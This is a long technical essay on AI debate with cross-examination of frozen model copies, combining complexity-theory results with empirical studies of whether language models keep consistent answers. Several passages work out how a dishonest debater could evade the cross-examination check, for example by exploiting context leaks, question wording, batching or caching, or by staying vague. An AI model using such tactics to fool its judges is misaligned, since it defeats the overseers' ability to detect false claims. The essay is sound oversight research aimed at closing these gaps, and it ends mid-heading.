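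A reader commenting on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for human teams. A debater would win outright if the opponent and the opponent's partner, questioned separately, gave different answers to the same yes-or-no question. But the reader noted that the questioner could ask about something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners would probably disagree. Showing the judge all ten answers would at least help distinguish an occasional slip, where nine answers agree and one differs, from the lack of a settled position, but the judge still couldn't tell whether an even split came from evasion or honest confusion.

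### Choosing among several correct answers

Honest copies can contradict each other even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose a claimant truthfully says that a connected graph can be coloured with two colours. There are exactly two valid colourings, each the reverse of the other. If every copy picks one at random, two copies asked about the ends of an edge pick opposite colourings half the time. They then give both ends the same colour, so half of all edge checks fail even though the claim is true and every copy answers from a valid colouring. Taking a majority doesn't help, because each vertex is red in one colouring and blue in the other, so the majority answer is random too.

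A fixed convention solves this problem. If the copies always colour vertex 1 red, the rest of the colouring follows. But the convention must not depend on the question. If each copy starts by colouring the vertex it is asked about red, all the copies answer "red" to every question and fail every edge check, even if they are identical and use no randomness.

For formulas in general, the convention could be to use the first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. Fortnow and colleagues place the task of finding it in the second level of the exponential-time hierarchy, which covers claims that an exponentially long object exists such that some condition holds for all others. Here, the claim is that one assignment satisfies the formula and every earlier assignment fails. Guessing a satisfying assignment establishes only the first part. This difficulty does not arise for deterministic computations,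 which need no witness and have only one correct record. Fortnow and colleagues note that provers for problems solved this way need only deterministic exponential time.

With a shared seed, the copies don't need to find the first assignment. If they all run the same random search with the same random numbers, they reach the same assignment. As with the convention, the question must not affect the search. Using even a few random numbers while reading the question could lead two copies to different assignments.

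The same seed would let a dishonest claimant hide a false implication in the chain. The people running the debate can prevent this by giving the critic the seed after saving the claimant's state. A critic with unlimited computing power can then work out the whole table and find any false clause, which an honest claimant won't have.

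## What happens when the answer depends on context?

A frozen copy acts as a fixed oracle only if its answer depends on nothing but its saved state and the question. Outside influences unrelated to the debate add noise, which the judge can treat like random sampling. But influences that carry information about the critic's attack, or about the questions put to other copies, let a dishonest debater's copies adapt their answers.

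Let s be the saved state, including any shared seed, let q be the question, and let c be everything else, including the other questions, the critic's later moves, the time of day, and whatever else the computer is doing. The condition is that changing c while s and q stay the same never changes the probability of any answer.

A false claim can go undetected if the copies learn even one bit about which clause the critic chose. For example, the formula with all eight clauses on three variables is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. If the copies can tell whether the critic chose an odd-numbered or an even-numbered clause, they can answer odd-numbered clauses from an assignment whose only false clause is even-numbered, and do the reverse for even-numbered clauses. Every clause the critic could choose then comes out true.

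### Conversation, memory, timing and role

Answers can depend on context most directly when the conversation still contains earlier questions and answers, because a copy can then fit each new answer to the previous ones. Language models do this even when nobody asks them to be consistent. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "yes" or "no" as a model's own answer to one question and measured the effect on its answer to another. For example, the inserted answer might be to "Is chess a sport?" and the next question "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The two conversations differed by a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

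Armstrong ran this test on 22 open-weight models with 3,600 pairs of questions. The first answer shifted the second, sometimes towards agreement and sometimes away from it. Removing one direction from a model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. In cross-examination, supervisors can instead delete the earlier messages, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest.

Memory can bring the same leak back, because some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. Notes written before the save are part of s and do no harm. But if one copy can add to notes that the next copy reads, the next copy can learn what the judge has already asked and adapt its answers. Every copy must therefore have the same read-only notes or no notes at all.

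A copy saved too late has already read the attack, so it can adapt too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's answers change between an early save and a late one by asking for its views before and after it debated, read or did research. Ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs by 54.7%. Reading political texts shifted Grok 4's by 27.2%. Ordinary variation between two askings probably explains little of this, since GPT-5's answers to a set of political questions shifted by only 1.7% after it did web research.

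In a debate with several rounds, a copy can predate some attacks but not others. A copy from round three has read the attacks from rounds one and two, and may interpret an ambiguous phrase in whatever way suits the remaining dispute. The 2020 argument about a long computation avoids this problem because the questions go to copies from the start of the game.

The prompt may also give a copy a role, such as defending a claim or checking someone else's. If every copy gets the same role, the role may change the answers, but each question still has one fixed answer. If the role depends on why the question is asked, the copies can use a separate table of answers for each role, like the provers with the red and blue tables. They can then adapt to the attack as far as the role identifies it.

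Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that one such cue had a small effect. On average, 40 model versions rated the same text 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt named the model itself, rather than another model, as the author. The label did not affect whether models corrected wrong answers. In the matched cases, all 34 versions tested corrected every one. Armstrong found a more striking effect in one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Changing only the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, reversed the sign of the mechanism through which an earlier answer affects a later one.

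### Why wording matters most

Supervisors can stop all these leaks by controlling what reaches a copy, but the copy must still see the question. If the question's wording reveals which part of an argument is under attack, even a perfectly isolated copy can use that clue, and the false claim can survive. The copy still meets the independence condition, because its answer depends only on s and q.

In the debate about primes, a critic might ask one copy, "Which two primes did you count between 5 and 10?" It answers "5 and 7", which puts 5 in the upper range. Another copy, asked "Do your two ranges overlap?", answers "no", which leaves 5 out of that range. The debater could have chosen both answers before the debate, as separate entries in one fixed table.

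A judge in complexity theory avoids this by asking for "bit i of state k" in a set format, so each bit has exactly one entry in the table. In English, a judge can ask for the same fact in a great many ways within 200 characters, and each wording has its own entry.

Context dependence does the most damage when a question's wording identifies the exact point in dispute. Suppose every question about a variable also mentions the clause that the critic has named. The table then has a separate entry for each variable in each clause, so a dishonest debater can fill in each clause's three entries to satisfy that clause without regard to the rest of the formula.

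The judge can fix this by letting the critic point to either a false clause or a contradiction. If the table gives each variable the same value under every wording, it is an ordinary assignment, and an unsatisfiable formula has a clause that this assignment makes false. Otherwise, some variable has different values under two wordings. The critic names the variable and the two wordings, and the judge puts each wording to a fresh copy. A critic who knows the table can therefore always defeat a false claim, provided someone can establish that the two wordings ask the same thing.

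### Deciding whether two answers conflict

A program can check whether two questions contain the same variable number, but someone has to use judgement when the wording is ordinary language. A commenter on the 2020 writeup by Barnes and colleagues gave the example of one copy answering "dog" and another "canine", which should count as the same answer unless the difference matters to the debate.

The judge has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, because the claimant could deny every contradiction and a dishonest critic could present two different questions as one. The judge only has to compare two short questions and two short answers, but a dispute over what the questions mean may need its own debate.

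Even honest models often give different answers to equivalent questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, with random sampling switched off. They kept only paraphrases that passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions asked exactly the same thing.

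In the worst case, the mark for the original wording differed from the mark for the majority of paraphrases on 23% of questions. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because answers that became wrong were offset by others that became right. An honest debater cannot rely on this offsetting, because a hostile critic can look for the wording that produces a mistake.

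Some of this variation may not come from wording. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions with known answers, then changed the labels on the answer options. GPT-4o scored 39 both times, but 11 of its answers changed. When they repeated the original prompt word for word, four answers changed, so relabelling accounts for only part of the difference.

Satla and Nagaraj made the same comparison for two groups of models running at temperature zero. Changing the labels or the order of the options altered about 7 to 17 more answers per hundred than exact repetition did. In a third group, whose requests left the temperature unset, the difference was below one per hundred. Anyone running a debate therefore has to measure sensitivity to presentation for the model and settings the debate will use.

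### Three ways to ask

Standard question templates come closest to the formal oracle. The judge's software could fill in a template such as "In claim 3, does 'between 5 and 10' include 5?" without giving the reason for the question. The template should also fix the labels and order of any answer options. This works for things that the debaters have numbered or can quote, but less well for a phrase like "the iceberg's displacement", where the critic first has to notice that the air bubble might or might not count.

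A second approach, raised in the comments on the 2020 writeup, is to ask yes/no questions and negate them at random. It was a response to the proposal that a debater should lose if two copies answer a yes/no question differently, since copies could satisfy that rule by always answering "yes". If each copy randomly receives either "Is the animal a dog?" or "Is the animal not a dog?", copies that always say "yes" contradict each other half the time. Their chance of avoiding a contradiction on seven such questions is 1 in 128.

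Copies that recognise a negation can still evade the critic. They can agree with every positive statement and reject every negated one, which makes them consistent on each question taken alone. Such copies would accept both "the upper range includes 5" and "the two ranges are separate". The critic has to ask about both statements and show that the statements conflict to expose the copies.

Negation can also make honest copies look inconsistent. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared answers about the same stories when "yes" expressed a given reading and when "no" did. With plain questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", and the share choosing a given reading differed by about 22 percentage points on average between the two versions. Negative questions reversed the lean in 19 of 48 combinations, so the errors need not cancel out when half the copies receive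 each form. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

How a question is negated also matters. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "yes" is an ambiguous reply to questions such as "Don't you agree?". "Does the range exclude 5?" is therefore safer than "Doesn't the range include 5?".

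The third option is for the judge to write the questions. This mainly protects an honest claimant, because a dishonest critic can no longer try out wordings until one produces a mistake. But a judge who has just read the critic's objection may phrase the question around it and reveal the attack. A weak judge may also know too little about the subject to ask the question that matters.

The judge could instead use standard questions wherever they fit and let the critic draft the rest. Someone who has not read the debate could then reword each draft before a copy sees it. The critic would still choose what to ask about, but the rewriter would know nothing about the attack beyond what is in the draft. Randomly negating questions is worth adding only if the model handles both the original and negated versions reliably.

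### The same question at temperature zero

Even an identical question may get different answers, and random sampling is not the only reason. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different outputs from sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common output appeared 78 times. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

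The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the server divides up its sums and therefore how it rounds them.

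These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one run in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another in which "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. That variation disappeared when they used 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

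Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 outputs were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that deterministic operation is still used mainly for debugging and verification, and suggests that the slowdown may be why.

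In a cross-examination, batch size may do more than add noise, because the other requests in the batch may be the judge's other questions instead of strangers' requests. Suppose an attack on the count takes one question, an attack on the addition takes three, and the server handles nothing else. The batch size then depends on which attack the critic has chosen. In effect, the copies have one answer table for a batch of one and a slightly different table for a batch of three.

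This is a small breach of independence. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that no information from one request leaks into another, so a copy cannot learn what the other questions are. The batch size can change an answer only where two tokens are nearly tied. To exploit this, a dishonest debater would need near-ties at the right entries, each resolved in its favor, which would be very hard to arrange. Still, one bit was enough to save the false claim about the eight clauses. Asking ten copies the same question in one batch and taking the majority answer does not help, because the batch size will usually affect them all in the same way.

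Caching can make answers depend more strongly on earlier questions. A server often stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Frozen copies all begin with the same saved state, so a server running a debate would normally reuse the stored calculations for every copy after the first. Reused and fresh calculations can round differently.

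*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect at temperature zero, running one request at a time, on tasks in which a model calls software tools over about ten requests. With reuse switched off, none of 800 repeated tasks differed in a single token. Switching it on changed the course of 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and software. Rounding has far fewer chances to change a one-word answer, so the rate in cross-examination should be much lower.

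In the same study, a server whose cache was restored to the same state before each request gave the same answers each time. The variation came from what earlier requests had left in the cache, and the independence condition rules out such influence. Supervisors can prevent it by turning off cache reuse or by restoring the cache before every question. If they also run one copy at a time on the same hardware and software, the batch size cannot vary either.

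### A test for independence

A practitioner can check for these leaks by asking the same question after different preceding questions:

1. Choose a target question that the copies answer "yes" about half the time.
2. Choose two preceding questions that point to different attacks, such as one about the count of primes and one about the addition.
3. In each trial, put one of the two, chosen at random, to one copy. Then put the target question to a fresh copy, using the same server, memory and settings as in a real debate.
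4. Compare how often the second copy answers "yes" in the two conditions.

If the copies are independent, the two rates should differ only by chance. Some trials that keep the preceding question in the conversation would be a useful control. Armstrong's results suggest that this should often change the answer, so if nothing changes, the chosen questions are probably too insensitive to context to reveal a leak.

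The number of trials needed depends on how small a shift the test must detect. The figures below assume the usual 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Shift in the rate of "yes" answers | Trials needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| 50% to 57% | about 800 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,600 |
| 50% to 51% | about 39,000 |

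The second row matches a well-known effect in people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. The chance that a respondent rated the two men differently barely changed, from 22.1% to 22.5%. Someone who compared only how often the two answers disagreed would therefore have missed the effect.

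Testing many target questions also increases the risk of false alarms. If 20 questions are each tested at the 5% level, on average one will appear to shift by chance. Keeping the overall risk near 5% requires a threshold of 0.25% for each question, which raises the number of trials needed to detect a ten-point shift from 390 to about 740.

At temperature zero, repeating one prompt 390 times mostly produces the same answer, so the trials need many different preceding questions. If the model's probabilities are available, the practitioner can compare them directly, but Kang warns that they may be too close to 0 or 1 to be informative. In a test of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When a "yes" has a probability of 99.9%, even a large internal shift may lower it only to 99.3%. Armstrong therefore measured log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio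 between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which makes such shifts visible.

The test cannot detect leaks through wording, because the target question stays the same throughout. Detecting those requires a second comparison, with no preceding question and two versions of the target. One version might ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 "in your count", and the other might replace that phrase with "in your addition". If the rates differ, isolating the copies more strictly will not help, and the judge needs a form of the question that mentions neither counting nor addition.

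## Do people and language models keep to answers they have not written down?

Language models usually do not keep to a choice they have not written down, but most do once the choice is in the text they reread before answering. For people, the evidence from the OpenAI debate trials of 2019 consists of impressions, not measurements.

### The OpenAI trials

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

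Those figures are targets, and the writeup gives no measured accuracy. The team first planned to collect many judgements from paid online workers and compare them with the workers' answers before they read anything and after they read a single explanation. It dropped this plan partly because it doubted the quality of the workers' judgements. It then tried smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The 90% target suited the team because it was changing the rules often and could quickly recognise a format that worked almost every time.

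The evidence for cross-examination itself comes from the people who designed the rules, who say it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They tested the rules mostly among themselves.

The iceberg argument is better evidence that debaters change what they mean than that cross-examination stops them. Debaters did switch between two meanings of "displacement", and honest opponents could not reliably explain the switch to the judge in the space they had. The writeup includes a question to a frozen copy that settles the meaning, but only as a worked example, and it doesn't report a judge's verdict on it.

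### Substitutes for copying a person

Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for copying a human debater. One is good-faith backtracking, in which the players replay the debate after a surprising answer. A player who is about to lose could keep the debate from ending by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. The team accepted this risk because it wanted to test a mechanism meant for machines, and human players could agree not to stall.

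Backtracking can show whether fixed answers help a judge, but not whether people keep to answers they haven't written down, because the player confirms the answer only after hearing the question.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside.

1. Alice and Bob add notes explaining what they mean. Both of them can read the notes, but the judge can't.
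2. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to later events, she challenges it. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to the round in question, then answers the same question.
3. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

An answer Bob adapted should look different from his partner's, so Alice's partner should guess right more than half the time. Barnes and colleagues said they had not tested this method.

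Readers of the writeup found several ways to exploit the scheme. Even if Bob is honest, a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should make a challenge. This is true even when a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

A challenge also leaks information, because Alice's partner reads the whole debate while Bob's partner reads only the beginning. Alice could make a challenge just to bring her partner up to date. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

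The same commenter suggested a simpler rule, under which Alice wins if Bob and his partner answer a yes/no question differently. Alice's partner would not take part, so the challenge would leak nothing to her team, but players could still exploit the rule by asking obscure questions or always answering "yes".

Another reader preferred open questions and gave a word-guessing game as an example. A player who claims to be thinking of a word can secretly switch to any other word that fits the answers so far. If Bob's partner has to name the word using only Bob's early notes, Bob must write it down at the start and stick to it. Asking whether the notes contain a word would be a weaker test, because the partner could guess that Bob will say yes.

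### A number that no copy has chosen

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot playing the same kind of game, twenty questions, never commits to a single object. Every object that fits its answers so far remains possible, and each new answer rules some out.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, keep to a choice they have not written down. He told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have stored different choices in different runs. When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten.

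The saved state fixed only the probabilities, as with any sampled answer, and here ten options were still possible. If a model strongly favoured one option, all its copies would name it even if it wasn't written down.

The closest match to cross-examination is a number-guessing test by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They gave a model a short conversation in which it had already agreed to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 1, and restarted the conversation before asking about the next. They asked each of 17 models all ten questions, 200 times each.

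If a model has settled on a number, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the rates added up to less than 0.05. The copies agreed that they had a number, then answered "no" for nearly every possible number. Models that reason before answering did no better as a group. The total was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o4-mini.

Copies that always answer "no" behave as a fixed oracle because their table of answers never changes, but that table describes no number. In a debate, a critic could refute an honest debater's true claim by showing ten of these denials. The honest debater needs the answers to be consistent with each other as well as fixed.

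A total near 1 does not prove that the player has settled on a number either. A player who picks a new number at random for every question says "yes" a tenth of the time, so the ten rates add up to 1. But if ten copies of this player are each asked about a different number, exactly one says "yes" only 39% of the time.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o comes close to this case. Its total was 1.085, mainly from 60.5% for the number 7, 20% for 6 and 12.5% for 8. At those rates, ten separate copies would give exactly one "yes" about 49% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the rate for 7 to 89.5%, and the chance of exactly one "yes" to about 82%. The strong preference for 7 then partly substitutes for a commitment. This doesn't carry over to other ranges: the same model's total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and zero with 30.

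### Improvising within one conversation

A player who can see its earlier answers may appear to have made a choice when it hasn't. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studied this with a game in which one player thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, that player says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place.

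They simulated a player who never chooses a number but gives only answers that fit at least one remaining number. Guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average against this player, the same as against an honest player. A more hostile player, who always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible, raised the average to 8.37. Neither player contradicts itself, so checking one conversation for contradictions would not expose either one.

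These players are adaptive provers, and separate copies would deprive them of the history they rely on.

Real models improvise less well. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice, and it contradicted itself in all five, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when they guessed that number, it replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, it named one that contradicted most of its answers in four games, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the simulation suggests why failure comes so fast. A simulated player whose answers fit its earlier ones on 95% of turns, and ignore them on the rest, still contradicts itself in 12% of games.

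Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for changes in a model's secret choice that its answers in a guessing game might not reveal. After each turn, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the model which of ten targets it had picked. When the targets were numbers, the reported choice changed on 43% of turns for GPT-4o, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17% for Seed-1.6, all at temperature zero. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its reported choice stable cut the rate from 37% to 14%, but the choice still changed at least once in 95% of games.

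Luo and colleagues treat these changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no earlier belief to drift from, since each branch adds new text and the model works out its answer from all of it. In his own test, changes almost disappeared once the text contained a choice, which supports his reading. On either reading, copies saved at different turns may give different choices, so in a debate all questions about a claim should go to copies from the same save.

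### Writing the choice into private notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of written choices. Its models either hosted Hangman, picking a secret word for a player to guess letter by letter, or played a patient with a secret illness. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into separate branches. In the first branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word or illness that fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed in the first branch and rejected the alternatives.

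They ran each combination of model, game and memory system 50 times. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

| Model | Hangman, no notes | Hangman, private notes | Illness, no notes | Illness, private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

In the runs with notes, a fixed procedure made the model rewrite its notes at every turn. Letting the model decide when to update them worked less well, with Qwen3 32B passing only 12% of Hangman runs. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, also failed most of the time because the secret had never been stated in the conversation.

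Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, which may explain part of its low score. Baldelli and colleagues count this as a failure, but it would do no harm in a debate. Cross-examination requires fixed answers and works best if the critic knows them. A debater could therefore write its commitments where the critic can read them, as Alice and Bob do with their notes.

A model's private reasoning can serve as notes only if the system keeps it. When Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, the summary of its reasoning gave "GALAXY" as the secret word. After they asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave "JUNGLE", and the model answered no. When they kept all of a model's reasoning from turn to turn, the model passed 82% to 98% of Hangman runs, but this took about ten times as much text as the notes. People running a debate should therefore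 check that a saved state includes whatever the debater wrote privately before the save.

Models reliably use a written choice when they only have to repeat it. After Shkolnikov put "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" into the conversation, both models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on that choice. When he asked for the underlying value instead of its number on the list, they gave the correct value in all 160 cases.

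Models find it harder to stay consistent when they must work out their answers from what they chose. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o got through 13.5% of 200 games without contradicting itself. Naming the object for it at every step raised this to 21%, and adding a list that ranked objects by size, weight and so on raised it to 27.5%. If contradictions were equally likely at every question, GPT-4o would contradict itself on about one in 125 questions without help and one in 190 with both kinds of help. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better.

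Huang and colleagues also tested models on a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, then rearranges and discards them until one remains. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number matches one set aside earlier. The best model that did not write out its reasoning succeeded in 26% of 150 trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which does write it out, succeeded every time.

Cross-examination is most useful when there are too many answers to write down. If a debater has only one number to commit to, the judge doesn't need copies. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest that a server should draw the number, publish a digital fingerprint of it before the game and let ordinary code score the guesses. A table with 2⁴⁰ entries would need a different approach, and the notes could contain a rule for producing the entries. Each copy would have to apply the rule correctly without seeing the others'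 answers.

### Separate questions and false claims

Questioning a model can expose false claims even without separate copies. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model examined another about a factual claim, asked follow-up questions and then decided whether the claim was correct. The test used 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. When ChatGPT played both roles and the verdict was the majority of three examinations, the method caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

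In "cross examination", the examined model could read the earlier rounds, so it could fit new answers to old ones. Most of the false claims were ordinary mistakes, which the model had no particular reason to defend. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had also given wrong supporting answers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may hold many false beliefs that agree with each other. Separate copies would not expose these beliefs, because every copy would repeat the same error. To catch the error, the judge or the critic would have to know that one of the answers was false.

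The experiments differ in how closely they resemble questioning frozen copies:

| Experiment | What the model could read when it answered | Did it match frozen copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, number guessing | The opening exchange and one question | Yes |
| Shkolnikov, ten options | The opening exchange and one question | Yes |
| Baldelli and colleagues | The first four turns, any notes and one question | Yes |
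| Luo and colleagues | The whole game so far and one question | Partly: the branches were separate, but each came from a later turn |
| Huang and colleagues, comparing objects | All earlier questions and answers | No |
| Kocakir and Ugurdag | All earlier questions and answers | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | The claim and all earlier rounds | No |

Kocakir and Ugurdag also mention *Lying to Win* (2026), which copies a game of twenty questions into parallel branches to see whether a model will deny the object it chose.

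None of the experiments in the table trained a debater to win under cross-examination. The three whose setup matches frozen copies show how well ordinary models keep to a choice when they have nothing to gain by changing it. A trained debater might learn to write better notes, or to keep its claims so vague that any answer fits them.

A direct test would be to train debaters with and without cross-examination and compare how often judges pick the right answer. It should include debates in which the questioned copy can read the later arguments, to separate the effect of freezing from the effect of asking more questions. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% would take about 200 debates in each condition, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

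## What changes when both debaters can be questioned and may randomise?

When the judge can question copies of both debaters, a debate can settle every problem in NEXP and in its complement class, coNEXP. The claim that cross-examination equals NEXP therefore holds only for debates in which the judge questions only the side arguing "yes". If each copy randomises its answers independently, the debate may also lack an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither debater would want to change.

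### Swapping the roles

coNEXP contains the problems whose no-answers have an exponentially long witness. "Is this succinct formula impossible to satisfy?" is one, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. The clause protocol settles it if the people running the debate freeze the debater who argues "no". That debater claims to have a satisfying assignment, and the debater who argues "yes" names a clause that the assignment makes false.

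Both the OpenAI rules and the formal definition allow questions to either debater, so these debates can decide every problem in NEXP and every problem in coNEXP. If they could decide only problems in NEXP, then NEXP would contain coNEXP. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers shows that coNEXP would then also contain NEXP, so the two classes would be equal. Nobody has ruled this out, but few complexity theorists expect it.

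Questioning both debaters also settles problems for which neither table is enough alone. The following example and the derivation after it do not come from published work. Given a satisfiable succinct formula, the problem is to decide whether the last variable is true in the alphabetically first satisfying assignment, where "false" comes before "true".

1. Each debater commits to a table that it says is the first satisfying assignment. The table must end in "true" for the debater arguing "yes" and in "false" for the other.
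2. Once both tables are fixed, each debater learns the other's table. It may name a clause that this table makes false, and it names a variable on which the two tables differ.
3. A debater whose table makes a named clause false loses. If both tables survive, the judge takes the earlier of the two named variables, after checking that the tables really differ there. The debater whose table has "false" at that point wins, because its assignment comes first.

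For the formula "x or y", the satisfying assignments in alphabetical order are false–true, true–false and true–true. The first ends in "true", so the right answer is yes. The debater arguing "no" needs a table that ends in "false", and there are only two. The honest table, false–true, beats both, because false–false doesn't satisfy the formula and true–false comes later in alphabetical order.

Every problem in EXP^NP translates into a question of this form. EXP^NP is the class of problems that an exponential-time machine can solve with an oracle for NP questions, including questions about exponentially long texts. It contains both NEXP and coNEXP.

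### When one side sees the other's table first

The debate becomes more powerful still if the side arguing "yes" fixes its table, X, and the side arguing "no" studies X before fixing its own table, Y. After a short public exchange, the judge questions copies of both and picks a winner. The right answer is yes exactly when there is an X such that, for every Y, the side arguing "yes" wins the exchange. A backtracking search can determine the winner for any given X and Y in exponential time. Problems of the form "there is an exponentially long X such that for every exponentially long Y, some exponential-time check succeeds" make up the second level of the exponential-time hierarchy, written Σ₂EXP.

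These debates also settle every problem in Σ₂EXP. Any such problem can be restated as whether there is an X that no Y can extend to a satisfying assignment of some succinct formula. The side arguing "yes" commits to X. Its opponent reads X and commits to a Y that supposedly satisfies every clause. The "yes" side then names a clause, and the judge asks copies of whichever debater holds each of its three variables for the values. If a suitable X exists, the "yes" side can commit to it and will always have a false clause to name; otherwise, the opponent can answer any X with a Y that makes every clause true. The class is therefore exactly Σ₂EXP, and reversing the order of the tables gives Π₂EXP.

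The result depends on the second debater seeing the first table. Suppose each table holds one bit and the side arguing "no" wins if the bits match. A debater who sees the other's bit can always match it, but one who has to guess succeeds half the time.

*Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) proved a smaller version of this result. In its model, k competing oracles fix their tables of answers in order, and each table can depend on the earlier ones. A judge then tosses about log n coins and reads a constant number of bits from the tables. Such a judge can decide exactly the problems at level k of the polynomial hierarchy, which has the same chain of "there is" and "for every" but with objects of polynomial length.

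Kiwi and colleagues also show that the power of the debate depends heavily on the number of questions. If the judge may ask each side only one question, answers have polynomial length, and the second side knows the first side's strategy, the debate decides exactly NEXP. The second side's answers to different questions then never have to be consistent with each other, so an exponential-time machine can work out the best reply to each question separately instead of guessing a whole table.

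That power disappears if both sides may randomise and the second side knows only the first side's odds. In the small-scale version, the class shrinks from NP to P, because linear programming can find the best odds. For polynomial-length questions and answers, Feigenbaum reports that Feige and Kilian proved the class to be exactly PSPACE. In this one-question setting, knowing the opponent's actual table instead of its odds is alone enough to raise the class from PSPACE to NEXP.

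### Players who forget

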